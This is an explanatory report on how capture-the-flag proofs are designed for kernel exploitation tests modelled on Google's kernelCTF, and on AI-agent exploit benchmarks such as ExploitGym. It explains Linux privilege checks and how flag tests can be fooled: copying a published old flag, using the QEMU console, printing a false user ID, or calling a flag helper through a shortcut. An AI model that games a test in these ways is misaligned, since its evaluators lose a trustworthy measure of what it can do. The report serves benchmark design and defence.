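# Root-only flags in kernel exploitation tests modelled on Google's kernelCTF

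## Background: Linux privileges, kernel exploits and Google's kernelCTF

kernelCTF is a programme in which Google pays security researchers for breaking into a Linux virtual machine and bringing back a secret string, the flag, that an ordinary user of the machine cannot read. Google started it in June 2023, out of an older reward scheme for its cloud platform, and it was still paying in 2026: gHale (2026), in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*, reports a bounty of $92,337 for a team at Seoul National University.

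Researchers have since borrowed the arrangement to test how well AI agents attack software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) does so most fully, with a benchmark of 898 tasks built on real vulnerabilities, 193 of them in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a known bug and has to turn it into a working exploit, with a flag as the evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what Linux keeps from ordinary users and how it does so.

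### The kernel and root

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and manages other programs' access to hardware such as disks and network cards. The processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode, in which code can access any memory or device, and runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode. To open a file or send a packet, a program makes a system call, which switches the processor into privileged mode at an entry point that the kernel has set in advance. The kernel then grants or refuses the request.

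The kernel decides whether to allow a request mostly by which user is making it. Every running program, or process, carries a numeric user ID. On many systems the first account created for a person has ID 1000. ID 0 belongs to root, the administrator, for whom the kernel skips nearly all of its checks. If a process running as user 1000 tries to open a file that only root may read, it gets an error. Privilege escalation means gaining rights on a machine that these rules deny to the user who started the program. It is "local" when the attacker can already run programs on the machine, as in every test discussed here.

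The user ID of a process is a number in kernel memory, and the permission check is a few lines of kernel code. Ordinary programs cannot change either, because the processor keeps them out of kernel memory, but the kernel can, and it constantly handles input from those programs. If a kernel bug lets some unusual sequence of requests change the wrong memory, an attacker may eventually be able to rewrite the records that the permission checks rely on, and no further layer inside the machine could prevent it.

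One common mistake of this kind is the use-after-free, in which the kernel frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it, even though the space may now hold something else. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes a 2026 case in the code that schedules network packets. Two operations could overlap so that one kept reading an object after the other had freed it. Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs, used that overlap to gain root access on a desktop Linux system.

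Such bugs can be very old. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* analyses another use-after-free, which had been in the kernel since 2005. Quang Le of Calif used it for a kernelCTF entry.

A program that only sets off a kernel bug, which this report calls a trigger input, will typically crash the kernel or produce an error report. Crashing a machine doesn't give anyone root access. An exploit is a program that uses the bug to gain control of the machine. Kernel exploitation tests measure whether a person or an AI agent can turn a bug into a working exploit.

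### Capabilities, namespaces and other barriers

Linux divides root's power into about forty separate permissions, called capabilities. An administrator can therefore let a program configure the network, for example, without also letting it read every user's files. An ordinary user's processes normally have no capabilities.

A user namespace is a compartment with its own numbering of users. Where the system permits it, an ordinary user can create one and be user ID 0 inside it, with a full set of capabilities that apply only to resources belonging to that namespace. Real root is user ID 0 in the initial user namespace, which exists from boot. A user ID check inside another namespace can therefore correctly return 0 for a process that lacks root's power over the machine.

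User namespaces have good uses, but they also let ordinary users reach more kernel code, including its bugs. Lee's exploit depended on this. According to The Hacker News' *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026), the program created its own user and network namespaces, which gave it the network-administration capability inside them without administrator rights on the machine. Le's exploit needed a different network capability and could get it the same way. This method doesn't work on systems that deny user namespaces to ordinary users.

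A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted programs. kernelCTF and ExploitGym both use nsjail, a sandboxing tool that starts a process with reduced capabilities and in its own namespaces. Containers use much the same mechanisms, but their purpose is to package an application with its files and let it run as if it had a machine to itself. Sandboxes and containers both share a kernel with the rest of the machine, so an attacker who controls the kernel can escape from either.

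A virtual machine is a simulated computer, the guest, which has its own kernel and runs on a real computer, the host. Taking over the guest's kernel does not by itself give any control over the host, which is why Google can invite strangers to break kernels on its servers. In *I Missed One TLB Shootdown and Somehow Ended Up Controlling a Page*, a hobbyist's account of a kernelCTF entry, Anand (2026) makes clear that he gained control of the guest kernel but never escaped QEMU, the program that ran the guest.

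The isolation between a virtual machine and its host can also fail, though kernelCTF does not require participants to break it. In October 2026, Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reported a flaw through which malformed network packets from a guest could expose the host's memory. Paulos Yibelo, the researcher who found it, claims that he could also make controlled changes to that memory in his lab.

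Kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) loads the kernel at a different address at each boot. Many exploits need to know where some piece of kernel code or data is, so with KASLR on, the attacker first has to find or guess its location. Defences like KASLR, which make a bug harder to exploit without fixing it, are called mitigations.

### From kCTF to kernelCTF

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, the organisers put secret strings, called flags, into systems with security holes. Contestants show that they broke in by submitting a flag, so no jury has to judge whether the attack would have worked. kCTF is Google's open-source infrastructure for running such contests on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster of machines.

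In May 2020 Google (2020) invited researchers to attack this infrastructure. It set up a hardened lab cluster on GKE, its commercial Kubernetes service, where they could try to break out of a container and read one of two flags. One flag was in the same pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) and the other was in a different pod. The reward was up to $10,000, whether the bug was in Linux, Kubernetes, kCTF or Google's own code.

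Google then raised the rewards quickly. *Trick & Treat! Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs* (Vela, 2021) announced that for three months Google would pay $31,337 for an exploit of an already patched vulnerability and $50,337 if the vulnerability was unpatched or the technique was new. Entrants had to connect to the cluster, "obtain root and read the flag", and submit the flag with a checksum of the exploit. The rewards attracted entrants such as Jheng and Ramdhan, whose talk *All Roads leads to GKE's Host* covers four successful submissions that used four different kernel bugs. By August 2022 the whole of GKE and its dependencies were in scope, but every flag until then had come from a container breakout through a Linux kernel vulnerability (Google, 2022).

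In June 2023 Google moved kernel exploits from its kCTF reward scheme into a separate programme, kernelCTF, with its own rewards and procedure. The stated aim was to concentrate on the latest stable kernel and on Google's experimental mitigations. The old scheme had by then paid out $1.8 million, with a ceiling of about $133,000 per submission. Sixty per cent of submissions in the preceding year had exploited io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up input and output, and every submission that got past the mitigations had used it. Google also restricted io_uring in its own products. The old scheme continued for everything else, and Google's *kCTF VRP Setup* gives 14 June 2023 as the date the scheme stopped accepting kernel bugs.

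The move from a shared cluster to dedicated virtual machines made flags more useful as measurements. On the cluster, an attacker could have obtained a flag through Kubernetes, the container software or the kernel, and somebody had to examine the exploit to find out which. A dedicated virtual machine running one specific kernel build leaves far fewer routes, and its operator can change one defence at a time and see how each change affects the exploits.

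### 0-day and 1-day bugs

The definitions and deadlines below come from a copy of Google's official online kernelCTF rules stored in April 2026. Most of the wording probably dates from late 2023 or the months after, since the copy still lists 6.1 as the latest long-term kernel and 6.6 as coming "soon". Anand's account of September 2026 concerns a target with kernel 6.12.96. Google may have changed some of the definitions and deadlines since the older text was written, and the rules reserve its right to alter details of the procedure.

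Under those rules, a bug is a 0-day if, at the time of submission, the mainline kernel (the central source tree that Linus Torvalds maintains) contains no patch for it and nobody has disclosed the vulnerability in any form. Even an automatic report from a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs, counts as disclosure. Every other bug is a 1-day. A 1-day usually has a patch upstream, in the source trees from which Linux distributions take their kernels, but a publicly reported bug that nobody has fixed is also a 1-day.

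Google accepts both kinds, which is unusual among bounty programmes according to KAIST's *One shot, Triple kill*, the abstract of a talk by a Korean team that beat all three kernelCTF targets with one 1-day. Google wants to learn exploitation techniques, and a technique works as well on a patched bug as on an unknown one. A company that only wanted its holes closed would have little reason to pay for an exploit of a closed one. Old bugs also stay dangerous for longer than the name "1-day" suggests. The fix for the flaw that Lee exploited reached the upstream kernel on 1 June 2026, and eight weeks later The Hacker News found that coverage across distributions was still uneven.

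The two kinds call for different skills. With a 1-day, the patch shows where the mistake was, and often someone has published a trigger input as well. Anand picked his bug because both were available, and he insists that his entry involved no new vulnerability; his work was turning a stale memory read into full control. ExploitGym's tasks also use known bugs. Wang and colleagues give the agent a description of the bug and a trigger input, but withhold the patch by default. A good score is evidence that an agent can exploit known bugs, but little evidence that it can find new ones.

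### One submission, in order

Entrants do most of the work before they connect to Google's server. Anand built a local copy of the target, where he could reboot, add logging and attach a debugger. He could also plant a practice flag there. Being able to read it meant that his exploit was progressing, but it earned him nothing because only Google's service issues real flags.

When the exploit is ready, the entrant opens an encrypted connection to that service. Google's system boots a virtual machine with the exact kernel build of the chosen target and runs the entrant's commands inside it as user ID 1000, within an nsjail sandbox. This command prompt is called the unprivileged shell, and the sandbox gives it fewer privileges than an ordinary user has. The flag is outside the sandbox, where root can read it.

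The entrant then runs the exploit, which may crash the kernel or do nothing. If it works, it gains control of the guest kernel, escapes the sandbox and reads the flag.

The next step depends on whether the bug has been patched. If it has, the entrant submits the flag and the details of the vulnerability through an online form, but does not yet describe the technique. If it hasn't, Google does not want the details; Vela had already explained in 2021 that the company would rather not have them before the public does. The entrant instead packs the exploit and its source code into an archive, computes the archive's SHA-256 checksum, and submits the checksum with the flag. Nobody can reconstruct the archive from this short checksum, and any change to the archive would produce a different one. Google therefore learns that somebody exploited the system on a certain day, and can check later that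 the exploit it receives is the one the entrant had then.

Only the first submission for a vulnerability on a given target earns the reward. A 0-day entrant is protected for seven days if a rival submits the same bug as a 1-day. Researchers do sometimes find the same bug. Lee planned to use one at a contest and learned only later that another researcher, Kyle Zeng, had reported it shortly before the event.

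The finder of a 0-day must report it to the kernel's security team (security@kernel.org) within the same seven days, then wait for the patch to appear in a mainline release candidate or a stable tree. Once it appears, the finder has another seven days to complete the form. The remaining steps are the same for 0-days and 1-days. The entrant sends Google a description of the vulnerability, still without the exploitation part, and the vulnerability becomes public on a security mailing list or through an entry in CVE, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

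The kernel's reporting procedure has recently become harder to reconcile with Google's rules. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the revised procedure as of December 2026. Reporters must now treat any bug found with AI help as public from the start. They post the fix and its description on the open mailing lists and send only the report and the trigger input to the maintainers in private. The kernel developers reason that several researchers tend to find such a bug within a single day, so secrecy only delays the fix. Google's older rules, however, withdraw 0-day status from a bug if the finder has reported its details anywhere other than security@kernel.org. It is unclear whether Google would penalize an entrant for posting a public patch in line with the kernel's own instructions.

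The last step is publication. Google recommends waiting 30 days after the disclosure, to give the industry time to install the patch, and then asks entrants to contribute the exploit and a full write-up to its public code repository. The write-up must explain each stage of the exploit and, among other things, why the exploit needs namespaces if it uses them. Google's draft *kernelCTF exploit submission style guide* also asks for code organised so that a reader can follow the attack from the main function alone. Entrants may publish earlier, but they will not be paid sooner, and they are not paid at all unless their contribution is accepted.

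An entrant may be paid months after capturing a flag, or not at all. In September 2026 Anand had captured his flag and published his source code, but his contribution was still awaiting acceptance, and an earlier entrant had already taken first place for that kernel version.

Because of the publication rule, kernelCTF has built up a public library of kernel bugs, each with a working exploit and a detailed explanation. Wang and colleagues took some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks from this library and the rest from syzbot, Google's automated kernel fuzzing service, which supplies bugs without exploits. The library tasks have the advantage of using bugs already shown to be exploitable, but their worked solutions are on the internet.

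## Where the flag is kept and who can read it

In a kernelCTF-style test, the contestant's program runs inside several layers of software. The flag is outside the innermost layer, and the program doesn't have permission to read it. The layer that holds the flag and the layer that blocks access to it determine what an attacker has to defeat.

### The layers from the outside in

On the host, QEMU runs as an ordinary program and imitates the virtual machine's hardware, including its disks and console. KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, lets most of the virtual machine's instructions run directly on the processor, so it is nearly as fast as a physical machine. The virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which contains the bug. nsjail runs on top of the guest kernel and starts the contestant's process as an unprivileged user.

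In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues run each AI agent in its own Docker container, separate from the target, with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. The agent can write and compile programs in its container, but it has to send its exploit to the target over a network connection. Having root access in its own container would not let it read the flag, which exists only on the target's side.

According to the NsJail documentation, nsjail can start a process in its own namespaces, limit its resources and filter its system calls. A longer feature list in another copy of the documentation also includes a separate set of mounted file systems, so a sandboxed process may not see all of the guest's files.

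nsjail doesn't enforce any of this itself. It asks the guest kernel to set up the restrictions, and from then on the guest kernel applies them, together with the ordinary file permissions. In ExploitGym the flag is on a virtual disk attached to the guest, so the guest kernel controls access to it. The kernel is therefore both the flag's guard and the software under attack, which is what the test needs.

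Other tests arrange the same components in a different order. In the contest task that *beyond root* (2021) analyses, a Docker container ran nsjail, which in turn ran QEMU. Because nsjail was outside the virtual machine, its restrictions did not apply to players inside the guest. It was presumably there to protect the organisers' server in case a player broke out of QEMU. In ExploitGym, by contrast, an exploit has to get past nsjail as well as gain higher privileges.

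An organiser also has to block access to the guest from the host. QEMU's control console, the monitor, lets an operator inspect the guest's memory. Wild West Cybersecurity's *qemu emulate* disconnects the monitor, mainly so that contestants cannot take the flag through it. A contestant who did so would have the genuine flag without having exploited the kernel.

### A disk that holds only the flag

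ExploitGym starts a new virtual machine for each connection. Wang and colleagues put the flag on a raw block device, which here is a virtual disk with no file system and hence no directories or file names. It is the guest's second virtual disk, so it is named /dev/vdb. That name belongs to a device node, an entry in the guest's file system that processes use to access the disk. The node has an owner and permissions, as a file does, and the kernel checks them whenever a process tries to open it.

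The organiser can easily make such a disk by having QEMU present an ordinary text file on the host to the guest as a drive. *ASIS CTF 2025 File No! Writeup* describes a contest task where the text file with the flag appeared in the guest this way as /dev/sdb, and root could print its contents with the same command that prints a file.

A simpler design keeps the flag in a file inside the guest. A write-up on CTFtime, a site that catalogues capture-the-flag contests, quotes a start-up script that makes root the owner of the flag file, removes everyone else's access and then switches to the player's account. In *HTB Cyber Apocalypse 2026*, a write-up of another contest task, the player starts as user 65534, conventionally named "nobody" on Linux, and gets "Permission denied" when trying to print the flag file. The kernel applies the same permission check to the flag file as to a device node.

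Wang and colleagues took a ready-made root file system (the files the guest needs to run) from kernelCTF and used it for the syzbot tasks too. Keeping the flag on a separate disk lets the organiser change it without touching these shared files. The paper doesn't explain the choice, but convenience was probably part of the reason.

Another advantage of keeping the flag on its own disk is that the flag doesn't have to stay in memory. Some contests instead put it in the initial RAM disk, a small file system that the kernel unpacks into memory at boot. CTFtime summarises a solution to one such task in which the player found the flag in memory and read it through Spectre, a processor flaw that leaks data across security boundaries, without changing any permissions. A short flag on its own disk can still end up in memory, because Linux normally reads the first blocks of a new disk to look for a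 partition table, and the flag is in the first block.

### How flags are made and checked

ExploitGym generates its flags dynamically, creating a new secret for the target environment instead of reusing a fixed one. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the secret changes with every connection or only with each new setup of the task. Either way, an agent cannot know the flag from its training data.

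Contestants publish old flags. *session opus200k 6.1 fail* logs a February 2026 session in which a Claude agent had to escalate from user ID 1000 to root in a test virtual machine and read a flag. As a hint, the experimenter supplied a published kernelCTF exploit for the same vulnerability on a different kernel. A comment at the top of that exploit contains the flag its author captured in 2023. That flag did not count in this test, but if a benchmark had reused it, the agent could have scored by copying it. ExploitGym takes tasks from the same public library, so it needs new flags.

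In its kernelCTF rules, Google calls the flag "a proof of successful exploitation" but does not describe how its servers create, store or verify flags. The published flag and Google's older scheme give some clues.

The flag in the log consists of a version marker, "v1", then the name of the target, "mitigation-6.1-v2", then the number 1689104499 and finally 40 hexadecimal digits. Read as a Unix time, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970, the number stands for the evening of 11 July 2023. Flags in the older kCTF scheme had a similar structure. Google documented their format as a challenge name, a timestamp and a field labelled MAC, for message authentication code. This is a short tag that a server computes from a message and a secret key:

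tag = MAC(key, name and time)

To check a submitted flag, the server recomputes the tag from the name and time in the flag and compares it with the one the contestant sent, so it doesn't need a list of issued flags. Without the key, a contestant can only guess the tag, whose 40 hexadecimal digits allow 2^160 (about 1.5 × 10^48) possible values.

If the last field of a kernelCTF flag is also a MAC, as the format suggests, Google can verify that its own system issued the flag, for which target and when. The flag doesn't show who read it or how, so it would still pass the check if a contestant gave it to a friend.

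The evidence about where kernelCTF keeps its flags is less direct. On the older cluster, Google stored them as Kubernetes secrets, which are meant for data such as passwords and keys, and replaced them frequently. They appeared as a file that the contestant could not see from inside nsjail. For kernelCTF's virtual machines, there are two clues. CTFtime lists a 2021 contest task, hosted on the same domain as kernelCTF's current server, with a note that players should read the flag from /dev/vdb. ExploitGym, which uses kernelCTF's root file system and initial RAM disk, also keeps its flag on /dev/vdb. Google's servers probably use a second disk as well, but neither clue confirms it.

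### One access check for three processes

Suppose three processes in the guest try to open /dev/vdb for reading, and all three can see the node, although a sandbox may hide it. The node has typical settings for a disk: user ID 0 owns it, its group contains no ordinary users, and nobody else has access.

The kernel first compares the process's user ID with the owner of the node. It then applies the permissions for the owner, the group or everyone else, whichever fits. If these don't allow reading, the kernel checks whether the process has a capability that overrides file permissions, usually CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE. Without a valid override, the attempt fails.

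For an ordinary user with ID 1000, both steps fail. The user is neither the owner nor in the group, and everyone else has no access. The process also has no capabilities, so the kernel returns an error.

The next process also belongs to user 1000 but has created a user namespace. Every user namespace has a map that translates user IDs inside it to user IDs in the parent namespace. An ordinary user may map only their own ID, so here the map has a single entry, which translates 0 inside to 1000 outside. When the process requests its user ID, the kernel therefore returns 0, but it still records the process as belonging to user 1000.

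The kernel uses its own records for the permission check. It compares 1000 with 0, finds no match and applies the permissions for everyone else, which don't allow reading. The process's capabilities in its own namespace include the file override, but Linux lets it use the override only on files whose owner and group both have numbers in that namespace. The real user 0 has none, since the map's only entry refers to user 1000, so the override does not apply and the kernel refuses access. If the process lists the node, it sees "nobody" as the owner, because Linux shows user 65534 in place of any user that it cannot translate.

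A second namespace inside the first would not help, because its map can only refer to users who already have a number in the first, and the real user 0 does not have one.

Real root passes at the first step because its ID is 0 in the kernel's records too, which matches the node's owner, who may read the disk. Even if the node's permissions allowed nobody to read it, real root could normally override them, because it holds the override capability in the initial user namespace, where every user has an ID.

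| Process | User ID it sees | User ID in the kernel's records | File override valid for /dev/vdb? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1000 | 1000 | No | Refused |
| Root in a user namespace only | 0 | 1000 | No | Refused |
| Real root | 0 | 0 | Yes | Allowed |

Wang and colleagues designed their flag storage to keep out processes that have user ID 0 only inside a user namespace. Such a process cannot open the device node for the disk that holds the flag. It also cannot create another node for that disk or mount the disk as a file system, because each requires a capability in the initial user namespace.

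Even a process with real root may be unable to read the flag, a case the table omits. An exploit can change a process's user ID to the real 0 while the process remains in nsjail, with the sandbox's limited view of the file system. If /dev/vdb does not exist in that view, the process has permission to open the disk but no path to it. Wang and colleagues therefore require an escalation that also escapes the sandbox. An attacker who controls the kernel can both change the user ID and escape, because the kernel's memory holds user IDs and the records of each process's namespaces.

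Linux makes the same distinction in many places besides files. Some operations require only a capability in the process's own namespace. One is chroot, a system call that changes which directory a process treats as the top of the file system. According to its manual page, which the Chinese security site 长亭百川云 reproduces, a process may use chroot if it has the relevant capability "in its user namespace", so namespace root can use it. Chroot is not meant as a security measure, according to the same page, so nsjail combines it with other restrictions.

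Other operations require the capability in the initial user namespace, and an ordinary user can't get it there by creating a new namespace. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes how this affected Lee's attack on the packet scheduler. He first demonstrated the bug with two operations that create and delete packet-handling rules. Both needed the network-administration capability in the initial namespace, so he had to reach the bug through operations that accept the capability from a user's own namespace.

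### Why "user ID is 0" would be a bad test

Where the system permits user namespaces, any contestant could give their process user ID 0 by creating a namespace, without exploiting a bug. They could therefore pass a test that checked for user ID 0 instead of using a flag.

Wang and colleagues can permit or forbid user namespaces in ExploitGym, mainly because namespaces affect how much kernel code an attacker can reach. An ID check would mean different things in the two settings, but namespace root can't read the flag on /dev/vdb in either, so the designers can compare results using the same criterion for success.

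Even if namespaces were forbidden, a printed user ID would not be trustworthy, because the contestant's own program prints it. The instructions in *session opus200k 6.1 fail* include a small trial program that correctly prints its user ID as 1000, but one edit could make it print 0. The program can't print the flag's value, however, until it has read it from the disk.

A more careful designer could have a trusted program in the initial user namespace look up the process's ID as seen from that namespace. The lookup would return 1000 for namespace root and 0 for real root, which would correctly distinguish the two. But the program would get the ID from the guest kernel, whose memory a successful attacker may have altered. An ID check would also miss exploits that read the flag without making the contestant's process root.

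### The helper program in ExploitGym's userspace tasks

Most of ExploitGym's tasks do not target the kernel. In 520 of them, the target is a vulnerable userspace program (one that runs outside the kernel), such as the video tool FFmpeg. The target program runs in a container as the user "nobody". Wang and colleagues installed a helper program in the container, catflag, which belongs to root and has the setuid bit, a file setting that makes a program run with its owner's rights regardless of who starts it. Anyone who can run catflag gets the flag.

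At first, the agent cannot read the flag because it cannot run anything on the target. It can only send input to the vulnerable program, which does not normally start the catflag helper. If the agent exploits the bug to make the program run code of its choosing, that code can start catflag and obtain the flag. Obtaining the flag therefore shows that the agent achieved code execution in the program. The agent does not need to become root because catflag already has root's rights.

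This arrangement fails if the target offers a legitimate way to run commands or read files. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded interpreters that let scripts do either, such as the Ruby interpreter mruby. The 185 browser tasks use a similar helper, and their target is a stand-alone version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The designers removed V8's convenience functions for running system commands and reading files.

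One of the V8 runs shows the difference between reading the flag and calling the helper. GPT-5.4 first tried to read the flag file directly and failed. It then gained control over what the V8 process executed, made the process start catflag and received the flag.

On a kernel task, catflag would defeat the purpose of the test. The agent can run its own programs on the target from the start, so if it also had access to the catflag helper, it could use that to get the flag without exploiting the kernel.

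## What a captured flag proves about the exploit

A submitted flag is just a string. It counts as evidence of a break-in because of an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody can guess the flag.
2. No interface that the contestant may use reveals it.
3. Only the kernel's access checks stand between the contestant's program and the flag.
4. The contestant submitted the correct value.

If all four hold, the contestant's program got past the kernel's checks. The scoring system verifies only the fourth during the test. The designer has to make the other three true beforehand, and any of them can be false even when the flag is genuine.

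### How the premises can fail

A flag as long as kernelCTF's is practically impossible to guess. A more realistic threat is copying an old flag, which a fresh secret prevents. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, used fresh secrets in KEX-bench, a benchmark of 45 tasks on Linux and Windows kernels. In some tasks, the agent has to read a random value from kernel memory that changes at every boot. The researchers also replayed material from earlier runs after a fresh boot six times, and the test rejected it each time.

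The second premise usually fails through an oversight, such as the open QEMU console that *Reading the Flag via QEMU Monitor* also warns about. Lee and Brumley (2026) had to close a similar gap in *ExploitBench*, their benchmark of 41 bugs in the V8 JavaScript engine. In early prototypes, V8's command shell could still read files, so an agent could have read the test's secret values off the disk.

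If an exploit prints the flag to the kernel's log, any program with permission to read the log can also copy the flag without exploiting the kernel. ExploitGym prevents this by giving each connection its own virtual machine.

The third premise is the hardest to guarantee. Spectre, the processor flaw from the earlier contest example, leaks data even when the kernel's checks are correct. The guest may also contain a buggy program that runs as root. A contestant can escalate privileges by taking over that program and making it read the flag, which the kernel correctly allows. Designers can lower this risk by including few root programs in the guest. Even when the third premise holds, the flag doesn't show which kernel bug the contestant used.

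A correct flag value doesn't show who obtained it. To connect a flag with a particular exploit, Google relies on the entrant's published code and write-up. ExploitGym relies on a second AI agent, the judge, which reads the full record of the run.

A designer can check the whole setup by running it on cases with a known answer. Jang and colleagues checked KEX-bench's Linux tasks this way with 108 cases, which included valid solutions, failures and deliberate attempts to cheat. All 324 runs gave the expected result. In a flag test, a known working exploit should obtain the flag, while a trigger input, a process with root only in its own namespace and an old flag should all fail.

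### Reading the flag, becoming root and running code in the kernel

A captured flag is evidence only that somebody read it. The attacker may not have become root or run code in the kernel. Google (2021) treated getting root and reading the flag as one step in its instructions to entrants, and the later kernelCTF rules are based on the same assumption. An entrant reporting a bug can simply enter "unprivileged user can get root" as the attack scenario.

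Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes an exploit that captured a flag without a root shell. The team's AI-based research system had found CVE-2026-23274, a bug in the kernel's packet-filtering code that could make the kernel act on an uninitialised timer. The exploit took control of the kernel while it was processing timers, outside any user's process. An exploit normally finishes by giving its own process root rights, but this one couldn't do that from there. Another common way of getting root also failed, so the team made the kernel read the flag itself and print it to the log.

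Google still paid for the exploit. The write-up gives the reward as $10,500 in its title and $10,050 in its text. The title is probably right, because the older kernelCTF rules offer exactly $10,500 for an exploit of Google's Container-Optimized OS kernel that uses user namespaces or io_uring. According to the write-up, the exploit opened the flag at /flag, so on this target the flag had a path in the guest's file system. That path could be an ordinary file or a link to a separate disk.

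The second case comes from the contest BITSCTF 2026, whose organisers had deliberately built a hole into the kernel. A program that used the hole kept running with the processor in privileged mode. The kernel would not let an ordinary user open the disk that held the flag, but TaklaMan, in *Pwn*, used the hole to read it. The program operated the disk hardware directly and sent what it read to the console, while its user ID remained 1000, an ordinary user's ID.

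Nebusec's exploit passed the access check because a part of the kernel with root's rights opened the flag. TaklaMan's avoided the check because its program made no request to the kernel to open the disk. Both attackers controlled what the processor did in privileged mode, but neither gave their own process root, so both exploits would have failed a test that required a root shell.

An attacker can also become root without running code in the kernel, by writing to the right place in kernel memory to change the exploit process's user ID to 0. Once out of the sandbox, that process can open the flag. Such a write is often about as serious as running code in the kernel. Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's Project Zero, treats write access to page tables as equivalent to kernel code execution. Page tables determine which physical memory each address refers to, so an attacker who can change them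 can reach any physical memory.

A captured flag is good evidence of a serious breach, and usually of kernel-level access, which in this report means running code in the kernel or reading and writing its memory. Showing that the attacker became root or ran code in the kernel requires looking at the exploit.

### Whether reading memory would be enough

An attacker might even obtain the flag without gaining root or changing anything in the kernel, by finding a copy that Linux may have left in memory at boot. Ordinary processes can't see this copy, but the kernel normally maps nearly all of the machine's memory into its own address space, so a bug that lets an attacker read any kernel address could expose it.

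To read the flag from memory, the attacker needs a bug that lets them choose the address, since a read that reaches only a few bytes past one object is unlikely to hit the flag. The kernel must not have reused the memory that held the flag. The attacker also has to recognise the flag among gigabytes of other data, which is easier if flags begin with a fixed marker and the name of the target, as kernelCTF's do.

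If an attacker could get the flag purely by reading memory, the four-premise argument would still hold in a sense, because the attacker would have read something the kernel was supposed to protect. Wang and colleagues' stronger claim for ExploitGym, that retrieving the flag demonstrates unauthorised code execution, would not hold, because a pure memory read doesn't execute any unauthorised code. The judge might still let it pass, since its task is to decide whether the agent used the intended bug. It is unclear how often this could happen on the 193 kernel tasks, because it depends on what each bug allows and whether the flag's block is in memory at the time.

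A designer could clear the cached copy after boot, although memory the kernel has freed may keep its old contents for a while. Or the designer could count such captures, because an attacker who can read all of the kernel's memory can also read passwords and encryption keys. In that case, the score should not be called "code execution".

For the heap tasks in KEX-bench, Jang and colleagues deliberately put secrets in memory by loading an extra Linux kernel module that creates blocks of memory with random contents. An agent that reports one of these values has shown that it can read kernel memory it should not see, but not that it can write to memory or become root. A secret on a disk that only root may open supports a stronger claim because an agent has fewer ways to reach the secret.

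### How the flag compares with other tests

A designer could also score exploits without a flag. The table compares the flag with four other ways to check whether the contestant's program gained rights that the system denies to its user.

| Test | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel crashes | Trigger inputs and other programs that only bring the machine down | Exploits that leave the kernel running |
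| The exploit prints user ID 0 | Root in a user namespace only; programs that print a false ID | Exploits that reach protected data without making their own process root |
| The exploit writes a protected file | Files that belong to root only as seen from inside a namespace; files left over from an earlier attempt | Exploits that can only read; writes that a crash destroys before they reach the disk |
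| A human reads the code | Convincing exploits that do not work on the target | Working exploits that the reader does not understand |
| The contestant submits a flag | Flags that leaked, or that came by a route other than the kernel | Root that is still confined to the sandbox; exploits that crash before the flag gets out |

Results from Jang and colleagues suggest how much a crash test would overcount. They ran 11 combinations of AI model and agent software on 25 Linux tasks, giving each the description of the bug and the patch but no input that triggers the bug. In 101 of the 275 runs, the agent caused a confirmed kernel fault or a report from the kernel's memory-error detector. Only 34 runs achieved the task's goal, such as reading a protected value or redirecting the kernel to a chosen address. GPT-5.4 triggered a fault in 17 tasks and solved 5. Solving a task did not require gaining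 root access, so even fewer runs would probably have passed a flag test.

A crash can be good evidence if the test checks how the kernel crashed. In some KEX-bench tasks, the agent has to make the kernel jump to a random address picked by the test. The kernel crashes when it gets there, and its log records the address. An accidental crash would almost never happen at that address.

Writing to a protected file shows that the attacker can change the system, which reading a flag does not. The designer should choose a new random text for each run and have the exploit write it to the file. A trusted program then has to inspect the file from outside the sandbox, and ideally from outside the guest, because a compromised guest kernel may misreport the file's contents. Checking a flag is simpler because the state of the guest no longer matters once the string has left the machine.

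Human review is slow, and experts can remain uncertain. Two ExploitGym authors examined 59 runs to decide whether each exploit used the intended bug, and both marked themselves unsure about one run. Review still helps with questions that can't be resolved from the flag alone, so kernelCTF adds it after the flag is captured.

Even tests for the same achievement can differ in which exploits they accept. To score code execution in V8, ExploitGym accepts any exploit that starts its catflag helper. Lee and Brumley object that an agent could do this through a leftover debugging feature, a much easier route than an attacker on the web would have. Their own test supplies a random name and requires the exploit to rename V8's main thread to it. JavaScript has no function for that, so the exploit must be able to make system calls itself. They acknowledge that this stricter test wrongly rejects exploits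 that finish in a different thread or by starting an existing program, and they recommend ExploitGym's version for measuring how many bugs yield any code execution at all.

They are less fair to ExploitGym when they say an AI judge measures its outcome, because ExploitGym uses the judge only after a flag check that involves no AI.

### kvmCTF and its six flags

Google uses a different design for attacks on KVM in the host's kernel. Participants in its kvmCTF programme start inside a guest and have to attack the host through an unknown vulnerability in KVM. Each level of success has its own flag, and Google (2024) announced these rewards:

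| Reward | What the attacker achieves on the host |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Escaping completely from the virtual machine |
| $100,000 | Changing memory at any chosen address (an arbitrary write) |
| $50,000 | Reading memory at any chosen address (an arbitrary read) |
| $50,000 | Changing memory only near a certain point (a relative write) |
| $20,000 | Crashing the host or otherwise putting it out of action |
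| $10,000 | Reading memory only near a certain point (a relative read) |

In a relative read or write, the bug determines the starting point. Rewards are not cumulative, so someone who uses an arbitrary read on the way to a full escape gets $250,000 in total.

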